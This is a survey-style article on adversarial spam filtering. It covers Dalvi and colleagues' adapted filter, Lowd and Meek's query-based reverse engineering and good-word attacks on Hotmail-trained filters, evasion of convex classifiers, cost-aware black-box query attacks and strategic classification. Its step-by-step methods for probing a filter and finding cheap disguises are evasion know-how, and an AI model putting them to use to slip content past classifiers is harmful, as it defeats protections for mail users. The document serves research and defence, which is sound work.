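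A spammer who takes the shortcut of ranking changes by reduction per unit of cost makes changes a and c, paying 3.0 where 2.0 would have been enough. This version is not the cheapest disguise for any original message. Change c alone is cheaper for x, change b is cheaper for a message that already contains a, and a message that already contains c needs no disguise. The adapted filter therefore adds nothing to this version's own small spam probability, and the message passes. The spammer keeps 2.0 of his gain of 5, whereas one who made only change c would pay 2.0 and be caught.

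A spammer who sends x unchanged does better than either. The odds are 20 to one that x is spam, but the adapted filter passes it because no spammer playing optimally would have sent it. All three versions that the old filter caught now get through.

The adapted filter is the best reply to one exact pattern of behaviour. It can do worse than the old filter against a spammer who departs from that pattern, even through laziness or miscalculation. Dalvi and colleagues listed suboptimal play and multiple simultaneous adversaries among the problems for future work. Even if every spammer played perfectly, two who gained different amounts from a sale would disguise different messages, and a filter built for one would misclassify some of the other's.

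### Finding the originals without listing them

The filter can't test every possible original, because there are far too many. Two results in the 2004 paper cut the search down.

The first (Lemma 5.1) relies on an optimal spammer making no unnecessary changes. If x′ is his disguise, undoing any one of his changes must bring the message back above the filter's threshold. In the version with a and c, undoing a leaves the log-odds at −0.2 and the message still passes, so an optimal spammer didn't make that change. Undoing c raises the log-odds to 1.0, so c remains a candidate.

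The filter can then test each remaining candidate by undoing that one change and running the spammer's algorithm on the result to see whether the cheapest disguise leads back to x′. For the version with a and c, undoing c gives x with a, whose cheapest disguise is b, so the test fails and no candidates remain.

Theorem 5.2 shows why it is enough to test changes one at a time. If x′ is the minimum-cost camouflage of an original message, it is also the minimum-cost camouflage of any message that has some but not all of the changes that turn the original into x′. For example, if change c cost 2.5, the minimum-cost camouflage of x would use a and b together, at 2.2. A message that already contained one of these changes would need only the other, so it would have the same camouflage as x.

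The proof uses the triangle inequality. Suppose the spammer could get the half-disguised message past the filter more cheaply by changing it to some other message x″ than by finishing the change to x′. Then going from the original to x″ by way of the half-disguised message would cost less than going to x′. By the triangle inequality, going straight to x″ costs no more than that, so x″ would be a cheaper disguise for the original than x′. This contradicts the assumption that x′ was the cheapest.

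So if undoing one change fails the direct test, no original of x′ differs from x′ by that change, whatever other differences it has. The filter only has to consider combinations of the changes that pass. The triangle inequality always holds for yes-or-no features, because they have no third value to go through.

It can fail when features have more values, as they do in the experiments with synonyms. "Inexpensive" and "tacky" are synonyms of "cheap" but not of each other. If the spammer may only swap a word for its synonym, he can't change "inexpensive" directly to "tacky", but he can change it to "cheap" and then to "tacky". Dalvi and colleagues described the costs in all their experiments as metrics, which would rule this out, so the theorem isn't guaranteed to hold for their synonym costs.

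Even the remaining combinations can be too numerous to add up, but the sum lies between two limits that are easy to compute:

Σ P(x′ with one change undone | +) ≤ Σ P(x | +) ≤ P(x′ | +) · [Πᵢ (1 + Rᵢ) − 1]

The middle sum covers all the originals that the spammer would disguise as x′. The left sum covers only versions of x′ with a single change undone, where that change passed the test. On the right, Rᵢ is the total spam probability of the versions with feature i restored to a candidate value, divided by the spam probability of x′. The expanded product includes every combination of restored features, even those the spammer would not turn into x′.

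The filter blocks the message if the lower limit is high enough to make blocking the better choice, and passes it if even the upper limit is too low. Otherwise, it can check the combinations one by one if there are few of them. In the experiments, the lower limit alone worked well. Using it can make the filter miss spam but can't make it block more legitimate mail.

This crude limit is enough for added words. If we remove one of the spammer's added words from a disguised message, the old filter must catch the result, so the odds that the result is spam exceed the threshold. If the word occurs in fewer than half of legitimate messages, the version with the word is rarer in legitimate mail than the version without it. Comparing the spam probability of the version without the word with the legitimate probability of the version that arrived therefore also gives odds above the threshold, so undoing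 a single change is enough to classify the message as spam.

### Experiments with a simulated spammer

Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on two email collections. Ling-Spam has 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. Email-Data has 642 legitimate messages, all about conferences or jobs, and 789 spam messages. They split each collection into ten parts and tested on each part in turn after training on the other nine.

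The spam in Ling-Spam came from one researcher's inbox. Androutsopoulos, Paliouras and colleagues (2000), in *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail*, warned that the linguistics list's messages were more specialised than most people's mail and that the collection could support only preliminary conclusions. They knew of only one earlier attempt to filter spam with machine learning, so few of the spammers can have had such filters in mind. This fits the assumption that the training data is clean, which mail from 2004 would have fitted less well. They also removed HTML tags, which also removed any disguise that used invisible comments to break up words.

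The spammer was a program that disguised the test messages by the best-response rule. He gained 20 from each spam that got through, and he had three ways of changing messages:

- Add words: he can only add words that the message doesn't contain, at a cost of 1 each. With equal prices, the gain works as a cap on the number of changed features, which is a limit on L0 distance.
- Add length: he can only add words, but each character costs 0.1, as if he paid for the amount of data he sent.
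- Synonyms: he can replace any word with one of its synonyms from WordNet, a database of English word meanings, at a cost of 1 each. Here the filter has one feature for each word position in the message, so repeated words count.

The table below gives the Ling-Spam results at each of the three penalties for blocking a legitimate message. Each cell shows the number of spam messages missed, then the number of legitimate messages blocked.

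| Spammer's method | Filter | Penalty 10 | Penalty 100 | Penalty 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no changes | old | 94 / 2 | 124 / 1 | 165 / 1 |
| add words | old | 481 / 2 | 481 / 1 | 481 / 1 |
| add words | adapted | 93 / 0 | 123 / 0 | 164 / 0 |
| add length | old | 477 / 2 | 477 / 1 | 477 / 1 |
| add length | adapted | 94 / 0 | 124 / 0 | 165 / 0 |
| synonyms | old | 408 / 2 | 413 / 1 | 414 / 1 |
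| synonyms | adapted | 164 / 1 | 196 / 0 | 229 / 0 |

When the spammer added words and the penalty was 10, the old filter went from missing 94 spam messages to missing all of them. The adapted filter missed 93. It undid almost all the damage, but it wasn't much better at catching spam that the old filter had missed even without added words.

The adapted filter had more trouble with synonyms. At the same penalty, the old filter missed 408 messages and the adapted filter missed 164. Dalvi and colleagues didn't explain why synonyms were harder, but one possible reason follows from the argument about added words. When the spammer swaps a word that legitimate senders hardly ever use for one they use often, the disguised message may be so common in legitimate mail that the filter still doesn't classify it as spam, even after adding the probabilities of all its originals. The filter is then right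 to pass it, given the penalty for a mistake. Some of the difference may also come from how the filter represents text in this scenario, since the published table has only one baseline without an attack.

The attack did more harm on Email-Data, because more than half the messages are spam. The old filter's average utility fell below zero. If all 789 spam messages get through and all 642 legitimate ones are delivered, the average is (642 − 789) / 1,431, or about −0.10 per message. The adapted filter still caught a large share of the spam.

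Speed wasn't a problem. The adapted filter took less than 5 milliseconds per email in all three scenarios.

Dalvi and colleagues also trained both filters on Ling-Spam and tested them on Email-Data, to imitate ordinary changes in mail over time. They reported results only slightly worse than when they trained on Email-Data itself, but gave no figures. The test may have been easy, because Email-Data's legitimate messages are conference and job announcements, and the linguistics list used for Ling-Spam also carried job postings.

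All these attacks came from a simulated spammer who had exactly the costs and gain given to the adapted filter and followed exactly the rule it was designed to counter. The experiments show that the filter can be computed quickly and that its approximations do little harm, but not how well it would work against human spammers.

### Why it blocked less legitimate mail

The adapted filter blocked fewer legitimate messages under attack than the old filter did with no attack. The reason is that the corrected spam probability is zero for some messages that look like spam. Suppose the old filter blocks a linguist's message because it looks like spam. If a spammer could have disguised the same message for less than 20, he would have done so. In that case, a message that arrives undisguised must be legitimate, and the adapted filter lets it through.

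With a penalty of 1,000, this greatly affects the score. Based on the counts in the table, the old filter has an average utility of 0.54 per message without any attack, and the adapted filter has 0.89 against added words. Nearly all of that difference comes from one legitimate message. A drop from one or two blocked messages to none, out of 2,412, is weak evidence of how large the effect would be elsewhere.

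Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach*, found the same effect with a related filter, which weights each possible original message by the estimated probability that the spammer would turn it into the message received. The size of the effect depended heavily on the mail. When the spammer could add up to two words, the share of legitimate mail blocked fell from 28.3% with naive Bayes to 13.2% on the Enron-Spam collection, from 6.6% to 3.7% on a collection from the University of California, Irvine, and only from 4.0% to 3.9% on Ling-Spam.

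In exchange, the 2004 version of the filter has the weakness shown in the eight-version example, and the Ling-Spam results show how serious that could be. With added words at a penalty of 10, the spammer got all 481 messages past the old filter. So each of the 387 messages it had caught before the attack had a disguise whose penalty the spammer would accept. If those 387 arrived undisguised, the adapted filter would give each a spam probability of zero and let it through. It would also miss most of the other 94, which the old filter had already missed. Dalvi and colleagues didn't report such a test, but their rule implies that a filter which caught about 80% of optimally disguised spam would catch almost none of the same spam undisguised.

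### Playing more than one round

In these experiments, the spammer never finds out that the filter has changed. Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, described the 2004 work as the first two steps in a series of best responses. In a third step, the spammer would respond to the adapted filter.

In the eight-version example, the spammer responds by no longer disguising x, since it now passes at no cost. The old filter is the best one against undisguised spam, but once it is back, the spammer goes back to making change c and the cycle repeats.

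Dalvi and colleagues also tried a longer game on Ling-Spam, in which the spammer disguised his messages by adding words. His algorithm only works against naive Bayes, and the adapted filter isn't a naive Bayes filter, so they had him imitate it. At the end of each round, he trained a new naive Bayes filter on that round's messages and the labels the real filter had given them. In the next round, he disguised his original messages to get past the imitation, and the real filter applied its correction to the same imitation.

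They justified this by showing that the imitation performed about as well as the filter it copied. But two filters can perform similarly and make different mistakes, and a spammer looks for the mistakes. In the table of eight versions, a message with change b passes but is blocked once a is added, while a message with change c is blocked but passes once a is added. No naive Bayes filter can reproduce both results, because a given change always moves its score in the same direction.

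In every round, the adapted filter scored well above plain naive Bayes, and its advantage was largest at a penalty of 1,000. But the game never converged, and the filter's average utility alternated between two values.

The words that the spammer added caused the swings. In one round he adds the words that count most strongly as signs of legitimate mail. They then appear in a great deal of spam, so the next naive Bayes model no longer counts them as signs of legitimate mail. The spammer switches to other words, the earlier ones disappear from spam, and the following model counts them as signs of legitimate mail again, so he goes back to them. The cycle repeats because each model learns only from the latest round. A filter trained on several past rounds might dampen the swings, but it would also treat more of the words that legitimate senders use as suspicious.

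Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues later proved, in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022), that a similar cycle can occur in adversarial training. They studied a classifier that adds up weighted features, and an attacker who can shift every feature by up to ε. Each feature has an average of μ in one class and −μ in the other. In one experiment, most features had a μ of 0.01, and ε was 0.02. While the classifier gives such a feature a positive weight, the attacker lowers its average in the first class from 0.01 to −0.01. A classifier retrained on the altered data gives the feature a negative weight. The attacker then raises the average from 0.01 to 0.03 instead, and the next classifier's weight is positive again.

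Balcan and colleagues proved that this training never converges when there are enough features of this kind and the training penalises large weights strongly enough. The game still has a Nash equilibrium, and every equilibrium has the same classifier, which ignores all the features the attacker can reverse. In the same experiment, one other feature was correct 70% of the time and was too large for the attacker to reverse. Taking turns produced a classifier that labelled every test example correctly before the attack and none correctly after it. When they put the attacker's best response directly into the training objective, the classifier labelled 70% of the examples correctly both before and after the attack.

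Unlike the spam game, their game is zero-sum, and its attacker alters examples of both classes and faces a limit on the size of his changes instead of a price. But it shows that players who take turns can circle an equilibrium without ever reaching it, so the alternating scores on Ling-Spam are no evidence that the spam game lacks one.

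## How does a spammer who cannot see the filter find a cheap disguise?

In 2005, Lowd and Meek objected that real spammers rarely know as much about the filter as FindMCC requires. The spammer in their model opens an account with the provider, sends test messages to it and sees which ones arrive. From each message, or query, he learns only whether the filter blocked it.

### The reverse-engineering problem

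The spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and he may query any others he likes. He also has an ideal message, xᵃ, which makes the best sales pitch for his product. Sending x instead costs him

a(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

where aᵢ is the price of changing feature i by one unit. Deleting the product's name, for example, should cost more than deleting most other words. Lowd and Meek call this a linear cost. If every aᵢ is 1, it is a uniform linear cost, and with yes-or-no features it simply counts the words he has added or removed.

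The spammer must find the lowest-cost message that passes the filter, a problem Lowd and Meek named adversarial classifier reverse engineering (ACRE). A family of filters is ACRE learnable if some method always finds such a message with a number of queries that grows at most polynomially with the number of features and the length of a full description of the filter and the two starting messages. It is ACRE k-learnable if some method, within the same limit on queries, always finds a passing message that costs at most k times the minimum. These definitions don't include the spammer's gain, so he first finds a low-cost disguise and then decides whether it is worth sending.

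Against some filters, no method reliably finds a cheap disguise quickly. Suppose a filter with n yes-or-no features passes only two messages, and the spammer starts with the more expensive one. The filter blocks every other message he tries, so he learns almost nothing from each attempt and can find the cheaper one only by luck or by trying up to 2ⁿ messages. Linear filters such as naive Bayes, which add up a weight for each feature, are much easier to probe.

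### Features that vary by degree

If features can take any numerical value, the spammer can measure the whole filter:

1. He starts from the blocked message and changes its features one at a time to match the passing message. At some point the label flips. The messages just before and just after the flip differ in only one feature, and Lowd and Meek call such a pair a sign witness, because it shows in which direction that feature pushes the score. This takes at most n queries.
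2. By repeatedly halving the difference between the two messages, he finds one that only just passes. He then moves the same feature one more unit in the safe direction. The message is now about one unit below the threshold, if he counts that feature's weight as 1.
3. He changes each other feature in turn until the filter blocks the message. A feature that has to move by 4 units has a weight of 1/4, and one that has to move by half a unit has a weight of 2.
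4. He returns to the ideal message and changes only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to price, until the message passes.

Suppose three features have weights of 1, 2 and 0.25, and changing them costs 1, 4 and 0.1 per unit. If the spammer's ideal message scores 3 above the threshold, he could bring it down to the threshold by changing the first feature by 3 units at a cost of 3, the second by 1.5 units at a cost of 6, or the third by 12 units at a cost of 1.2. Changing the third feature is cheapest, even though it has the smallest weight.

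The spammer needs to change only one feature because nothing limits how far he can change it, so he never has to solve a knapsack problem to choose a combination of features. Lowd and Meek proved that this method gets within any chosen percentage of the minimum cost with a polynomial number of queries.

### Features that are present or absent

A word is either in the message or not, so the spammer can't measure its weight by varying it gradually. He may not even be able to tell whether it has any effect. Suppose four words have weights of 3, 5, 8 and 9, a fifth has a weight of 0.5, and the filter blocks scores above 16. The fifth word matters only when the others add up to exactly 16, as 3, 5 and 8 do. If the threshold were 15, no combination would add up to it, and the fifth word would never change a label. Deciding whether a set of numbers contains a subset with a given total is NP-complete,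 so it is also NP-complete to decide whether a feature has a sign witness, a pair of messages that differ only in that feature and get different labels.

Lowd and Meek avoided this problem by not trying to learn all the weights. Their spammer starts with the passing message, which differs greatly from his ideal message, and reduces the number of changes between them in two ways. He undoes any single change that he can undo without getting the message blocked. He also replaces any two changes with one new change if the message still passes. Each successful step leaves one fewer change, and he stops when no further step works.

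With a uniform linear cost, the result costs at most twice the minimum. Suppose the ideal message needs its score lowered by 12 and the cheapest disguise does this with four changes. At least one of them must lower the score by 3 or more. Now suppose the spammer has stopped at a disguise with nine changes, none of them among those four. He can't undo any of the nine and still pass the filter, so any eight together lower the score by less than 12. If we split eight of them into four pairs, at least one pair lowers it by less than 3. He could have replaced that pair with the single change that lowers it by 3 or more, so he wouldn't have stopped. The same argument works whenever the disguise has more than twice as many changes as the cheapest one, after setting aside any changes the two share.

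Since all changes cost the same here, a spammer who knew the filter's weights could easily find the cheapest disguise. One who cannot see the filter therefore pays at most twice as much for his disguise, not counting the cost of his queries. Lowd and Meek did not prove such a limit for yes-or-no features that cost different amounts to change.

### The attack on Hotmail's mail

Lowd and Meek trained two linear filters, with almost 290,000 yes-or-no features, on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate. One was naive Bayes, which estimates each word's frequency separately, and the other was a maximum entropy filter, which chooses its weights to predict the labels as well as possible. Both blocked 10% of the legitimate mail in the test set, although some of that came from inconsistent labelling.

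The spammer could add or remove words from one of three lists: a dictionary of 23,000 English words, the 1,000 English words most common in the training mail, or 1,000 random English words that the filter used. Adding or removing a word cost 1. Lowd and Meek ran the attack 1,000 times for each combination of filter and list.

| Word list | Filter | Median words changed | Median cost relative to the minimum | Median queries | Most queries |
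|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dictionary | naive Bayes | 23 | 1.136 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| dictionary | maximum entropy | 10 | 1.167 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| common words | naive Bayes | 34 | 1.105 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| common words | maximum entropy | 12 | 1.108 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| random words | naive Bayes | 31 | 1.120 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| random words | maximum entropy | 12 | 1.158 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

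In every setting, at least half the disguises cost no more than 17% above the minimum. The worst disguise cost 50% more than the minimum, well below the proven limit of 100%. The shorter lists cut the number of queries by a factor of ten or more and made the disguises only slightly longer.

These figures leave out the 16.3% of naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of maximum entropy runs that failed at the start because the spammer never found a sign witness. At that stage he could only swap words in the bodies of his two starting messages, and other features, such as the subject line, sometimes decided the label no matter which words he swapped. Lowd and Meek thought he could usually succeed by changing the subject line too or by starting from another pair of messages, but they didn't test this.

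The maximum entropy filter missed 31% fewer spam messages than naive Bayes, but evading it took fewer than half as many changes. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek traced this to the size of the weights. When a filter relies heavily on a few features, the spammer can find a few changes that are very effective. The maximum entropy filter's strongest sign of legitimate mail gave a typical blocked spam 63% of what it needed to get through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes.

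### Filters that aren't linear

Lowd and Meek's results cover only a few kinds of filter. According to *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017), Vorobeychik and Li later showed that an attacker can efficiently reverse-engineer any classifier that a defender can efficiently learn. In *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010), Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues showed that an attacker can often find a cheap disguise without reverse-engineering the filter.

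They studied filters for which either the blocked inputs or the passing inputs form a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. Both regions are convex for a linear filter, but only the passing region is convex for an intrusion detector that passes everything within a certain distance of normal traffic. Learning a general convex region can take exponentially many queries, but the attacker only needs to find one cheap input that passes.

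Suppose the blocked region is convex and the spammer's cost is linear, meaning a weighted L1 distance from his ideal message. The messages that cost at most C then form a ball around the ideal message. With D features, the ball has 2D corners, each of which differs from the ideal message in a single feature. The spammer tests these corners against the filter. If all of them are blocked, convexity implies that the whole ball is blocked, so any disguise must cost more than C. If one passes, it is a disguise that costs C. Either result gives him a new lower or upper bound on the minimum cost, and he repeats the test with a value of C between the bounds.

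With 100 features and a minimum known to lie between 1 and 1,000, seven rounds are enough to get within 10% of it. Each round takes at most 200 queries, so the whole search takes at most 1,400. Nelson and colleagues also proved that every method sometimes needs at least as many queries as there are features, so theirs leaves limited room for improvement.

The method works because an L1 ball has flat sides. An L2 ball bulges between the same corners, and the filter may pass a point on the bulge even if it blocks every corner. With 100 features, their theorem implies that any method needs, in the worst case, at least about 10³⁷ queries to get within 10% of the minimum L2 cost and at least about 1.3 million to get within a factor of two.

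| Cost | Queries needed if the blocked region is convex | Queries needed if the passing region is convex |
|---|---|---|
| Lp with p below 1 | polynomial | no efficient method in general |
| L1 | polynomial | polynomial, using random sampling |
| L2 | exponential for any fixed accuracy | polynomial, using random sampling |
| L-infinity | exponential to get within any factor below 2 | polynomial, using random sampling |

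The exponential limits don't protect a linear filter, because its passing region is also convex. But random sampling still needs many queries, since the number grows roughly as the fifth power of the number of features.

The attackers in these proofs can query any combination of feature values. Nelson and colleagues acknowledged that a real spammer has to send an email that produces those values, which is often difficult. They also acknowledged that he may know only some of the features or get unreliable answers. The filter in the proofs also stays the same throughout the search.

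### What a query costs

Under the "polynomially many" standard, a method that needs a million queries can count as efficient, and every query counts the same. In Lowd and Meek's attack on yes-or-no features, almost all the queries are blocked messages. Whenever a disguise with fewer changes passes, the spammer keeps it and has one fewer change to remove, so if his two starting messages differ in 1,000 words, this can happen at most 1,000 times. The remaining queries, perhaps 260,000 in the median dictionary run against naive Bayes, fail, and a provider that watches for spammers would notice an account whose messages were nearly all blocked.

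Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, proposed charging extra for these failures:

cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

Here c₀ is the ordinary cost of a query, and c_flagged is the additional cost when the classifier flags the input as bad, since a flag may get the attacker's account suspended. They examined attacks on image classifiers that output only a label. The classifier flagged at least half the queries in every attack they measured, and 84% in one.

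Many of the flagged queries come from the way attackers search for the boundary between a passing image and a flagged one. They usually test the midpoint and repeat, and about half the midpoints are flagged. Debenedetti and colleagues compared the task to finding the highest floor from which one can drop an egg without breaking it, where a broken egg is a flagged query. Someone with a single egg has to start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time. An attacker can start at the passing image and move towards the original in small steps until the classifier flags one query. He can also accept two flagged queries, taking large steps until the first and then small steps within the last interval.

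If the boundary can lie in any of 1,000 positions, halving takes about 10 queries, of which about 5 are flagged. Small steps take up to 1,000 queries with one flagged, and the two-stage search takes up to about 63 with two flagged. At an ordinary price of 1, the costs are:

| Extra price of a flagged query | Halving | Two stages | Small steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 83 | 1,010 |
| 100 | 510 | 263 | 1,100 |
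| 10,000 | 50,010 | 20,063 | 11,000 |

Debenedetti and colleagues built attacks around such searches and cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. Their most careful attack under an L2 limit cut flagged queries by a factor of at most 1.8, but needed 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged ones. They estimated that this would be worthwhile only if a flagged query cost about 1,000 times as much as an unflagged one. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) objects that these attacks still produce a few hundred flagged queries, which is plenty to alert a defender.

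Unflagged queries can also add up. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) gives the example of someone testing images on X, where an account can post 2,400 times a day and loses access after roughly 5 to 10 violations. An attack with 100 flagged queries would use up 10 accounts at 10 violations each. A million unflagged queries in the same attack would exhaust the daily limits of about 400 accounts. An attacker could instead wait for the limits to reset, but with one account he would need more than a year.

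The framework takes the price ratio as an input, with an unflagged query costing 1 and a flagged one costing c*. At each step the attacker divides the remaining interval in the ratio 1 to c*, with the shorter part at the passing end, and tests the dividing point. This method is ordinary halving when c* is 1 and approaches a search in small steps as c* grows. When c* was 1,000, ordinary halving cost about 2.5 times as much as this method.

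Many image attacks use most of their queries to test random points around the boundary and work out which direction to move in. Salmani and colleagues moved these points towards the passing side, so that fewer were flagged, and gave each flagged answer more weight to compensate. This made little difference when a flagged query cost 2 or 5 times as much as a passing one. When it cost 100 or 1,000 times as much, an attacker could find an image change about 40% smaller for the same total cost. They had to assume that the boundary is nearly straight near the point being tested.

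A spammer can't use these methods unchanged, because they rely on moving an image by small degrees. The pricing carries over directly.

### Spreading the search over a campaign

A spammer pays for the search once and can then send the disguised message to as many people as he likes. If the search costs S, each message brings in the gain and the disguise costs W per message, a campaign of N messages makes a profit when

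N × (gain − W) > S

In Dalvi and colleagues' experiments, the spammer gained 20 for each spam message that got past the filter, and adding a word usually cost 1. The median dictionary disguise against Lowd and Meek's naive Bayes filter took 23 changes, so at those prices it would lose money on every message even if queries were free. Against the maximum entropy filter, the median disguise took 10 changes, which would leave a profit of 10 per message before the cost of its 119,000 queries. The table spreads that cost over campaigns of different sizes. It uses one price for all queries because nearly all of them are blocked.

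| Messages sent | Search cost per message if a query costs 1 | If a query costs 100 | If a query costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 11.9 | 1,190 | 11,900 |
| 100,000 | 1.19 | 119 | 1,190 |
| 1 million | 0.12 | 11.9 | 119 |
| 10 million | 0.01 | 1.19 | 11.9 |
| 100 million | 0.001 | 0.12 | 1.19 |

The spammer profits wherever the figure is below 10. He breaks even after 11,900 messages if each query costs 1, and after 11.9 million if each costs 1,000. Raising the price of queries therefore deters small campaigns long before it deters large ones.

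He can get still more use out of his queries by searching for words that work in many different messages. In Lowd and Meek's study of good word attacks, the spammer finds a message that the filter only just blocks, then tests dictionary words by adding them one at a time. If a word gets the message through, the filter treats it as a sign of legitimate mail, and he can add it to other spam too. Building a simple list of these words from a 23,000-word dictionary takes at most 23,000 queries after he has found the starting message. With lists built from queries, he could get half of all blocked spam past either filter by adding 30 words to each message.

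Without queries, he needed up to 150 words for the same result. He chose words that were common in public collections of ordinary English and rare in public collections of spam. But the best collection of ordinary English depended on the filter. Words from Reuters news articles worked best against naive Bayes, where he needed 112, and worst against maximum entropy, where he needed 735. For words from Usenet, a discussion network, the figures were 257 and 149. A spammer who doesn't know which filter he faces can't tell which collection to use, but he could find out with a few queries.

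These savings last only until the filter changes. Lowd and Meek found in preliminary tests that frequent retraining worked well against good word attacks, especially when they gave the newest messages extra weight. Suppose a spammer sends 10 million messages over ten days and each query costs 100. One search for the whole run adds 1.19 to the cost of each message. If daily retraining forces him to search again every day, each search covers only a million messages and adds 11.9 to the cost of each, which is more than the 10 he earns from it.

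## What should the filter do when it must commit first or does not know the spammer's costs?

The adapted filter of 2004 is optimal only against the spammer's last move. A designer who expects him to respond again can look for the filter that performs best after that response. This is a Stackelberg game in which the designer moves first.

The earlier example of one message in eight versions shows how much this matters. Suppose the spammer can send only these eight versions, his gain is still 5, and undoing a change costs as much as making it. Of 10,000 spam and 10,000 legitimate messages, 199 spam and 135 legitimate ones match one of the eight versions.

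| Filter | What the spammer does | Spam missed | Legitimate mail blocked | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| old | changes nothing | 27 | 25 | 52 |
| old | responds to the old filter | 199 | 25 | 224 |
| adapted | responds to the old filter | 7 | 30 | 37 |
| adapted | responds to the adapted filter | 199 | 30 | 229 |
| blocks all eight versions | finds no version that passes | 0 | 135 | 135 |

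The spammer can turn any version into any other for at most 4.2, which is less than his gain. A filter that passes even one version therefore lets in all 199 spam messages, so the designer may as well block all eight versions or pass them all. She should block them if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, but pass them if blocking a legitimate message is ten times as bad as missing a spam message.

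### Strategic classification

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, studied the general case in which the classifier commits first. Their opening example is a school that learns that pupils from homes with many books do well. If the school admits pupils on that basis, parents can fill an attic with unread books. Schools and lenders often keep their criteria secret for this reason, but the criteria can leak, and outsiders can infer a lot about them from the decisions. Hardt and colleagues asked how well a classifier can perform when everyone knows how it works.

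In their game, Jury publishes a classifier that accepts or rejects each input. Contestant sees the classifier and may alter his input at a cost. He receives 1 if the input is accepted and −1 if it is rejected, so he gains 2 by turning a rejection into an acceptance. He decides whether to alter the input by the same rule as the 2004 spammer. Jury's payoff is the share of inputs for which her decision on the altered input matches the original's true label. She knows the cost function but learns about the true labels only from labelled examples.

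In Hardt and colleagues' game, good candidates can respond too, which they can't in the 2004 game. Hardt and colleagues described the 2004 game as zero-sum and objected that admitting a good student benefits both sides. The 2004 game isn't zero-sum, but it does leave out this case.

### Why one threshold is enough

Hardt and colleagues found an efficient method for a class of costs that they called separable:

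c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}

In the simplest case, c₁ and c₂ are the same function, g. For a spammer, g(x) can stand for the value he gives up by sending message x instead of his best sales pitch. Removing a link to his shop raises g, and he pays the increase. A change that doesn't raise g is free. (In their own spam example, Hardt and colleagues define g as the message's value to the spammer, which would reverse the sign.)

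Suppose the lowest value of g among the messages a filter passes is 5. A sender whose original message has a g above 3 can change it into the message with that lowest value for less than 2. A sender whose original message has a g of 3 or less can't afford to reach any message that passes. The outcome therefore depends only on the lowest value, however complicated the filter is, so the designer can replace the filter with the rule "pass every message with a g of at least 5".

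This leaves her with only the threshold to learn. With m labelled messages, she tries at most m + 1 thresholds, counts the mistakes each would cause after everyone has responded, and keeps the one with the fewest. If she wants to accept senders whose original g is above 3, she publishes a threshold of 5. Legitimate senders between 3 and 5 then have to pay to raise their g. If they don't respond, as in the 2004 game, the filter blocks them.

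The method works however complicated the real difference between spam and legitimate mail is, but Hardt and colleagues guarantee only that it comes close to the best result possible after gaming. That result may be poor if g has little to do with whether a message is spam. By their formula, guaranteeing a result within 10 percentage points of the best with 95% confidence takes about 400,000 examples.

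The costs in the 2004 paper aren't separable. If a cost is separable and leaving a message alone is free, then undoing any change that costs something is free. In the 2004 experiment with synonyms, though, swapping a word cost 1 in either direction. Hardt and colleagues extended their method to costs that are the minimum of k separable functions, which covers every cost on a finite set of messages. But the running time grows exponentially with k, and in the worst case k is the square of the number of possible messages, or about a million with ten yes-or-no features.

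They also proved that getting very close to the best result is NP-hard for some metrics (symmetric costs that obey the triangle inequality). Their proof uses a metric with only two distances, 1.5 and 2.5, so each change is either just worth making or just too expensive. It doesn't show that the problem is hard for the particular costs used in 2004.

More computing power wouldn't remove every difficulty. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) proves that a family of classifiers that is learnable from a limited number of examples can stop being so once people respond to the classifier, even when the cost function is very simple.

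### The experiment on 7,076 tips

Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 "tips" (short reviews of places) from the Brazilian social network Apontador, half of which were spam. They used the 15 features that best separated spam from other tips, rescaled each to a standard deviation of 1, and gave each a cost coefficient.

| Coefficient | Meaning | Features |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | costly to decrease | tips on the place's page, the place's rating, emails, contact details, URLs, phone numbers, numeric characters |
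| 1 | costly to increase | two sentiment scores, number of followers, ratio of followers to accounts followed |
| 0.1 | cheap to increase | words, distinct words, tips posted by the user, capital letters |

The coefficients mainly stand for lost revenue. A spam tip without a link or phone number brings in little business, and few people read a tip on the page of a low-rated place. Writing a longer tip costs the spammer almost nothing. Hardt and colleagues said they had not tried to make the costs realistic and called the values "rather arbitrary".

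The cost of a change is the sum of each coefficient times the change in its feature, or zero if that sum is negative. With this cost, the filter scores tips using the same 15 coefficients, and the data determine only the threshold. This can work only if the features that spammers find costly to change also distinguish spam from other tips.

The sum also lets one change cancel the cost of another. Removing one standard deviation's worth of URLs costs a spammer 1, but if he also loses one standard deviation's worth of followers, the total cost is zero. This trade doesn't change his score under Hardt and colleagues' filter, but it helps him against a filter with different weights. Hardt and colleagues therefore expected a standard classifier to do very badly if their cost function were exactly right.

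To make the comparison fairer, the experiments gave the simulated spammers a different cost from the one the method assumed. The true cost included a squared-distance term, so trades that were free under the assumed cost no longer were. Its coefficients also differed from the assumed ones, and in one test the two sets pointed about 23 degrees apart. The experiments also varied the spammers' budget for gaming. The method beat a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier, even with only a little gaming. The paper reports these results as curves, without a table of accuracies.

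Adding the support vector machine's weights to the assumed cost coefficients did better still over a range of settings. The filter's score then depended partly on the data and partly on what was costly for the spammer to change.

The tips were real, but the gaming was simulated with a variant of the assumed cost. The test therefore shows that the method tolerates moderate errors in the coefficients, but gives little evidence of how Apontador's spammers would have responded.

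### When neither side sees the other's move

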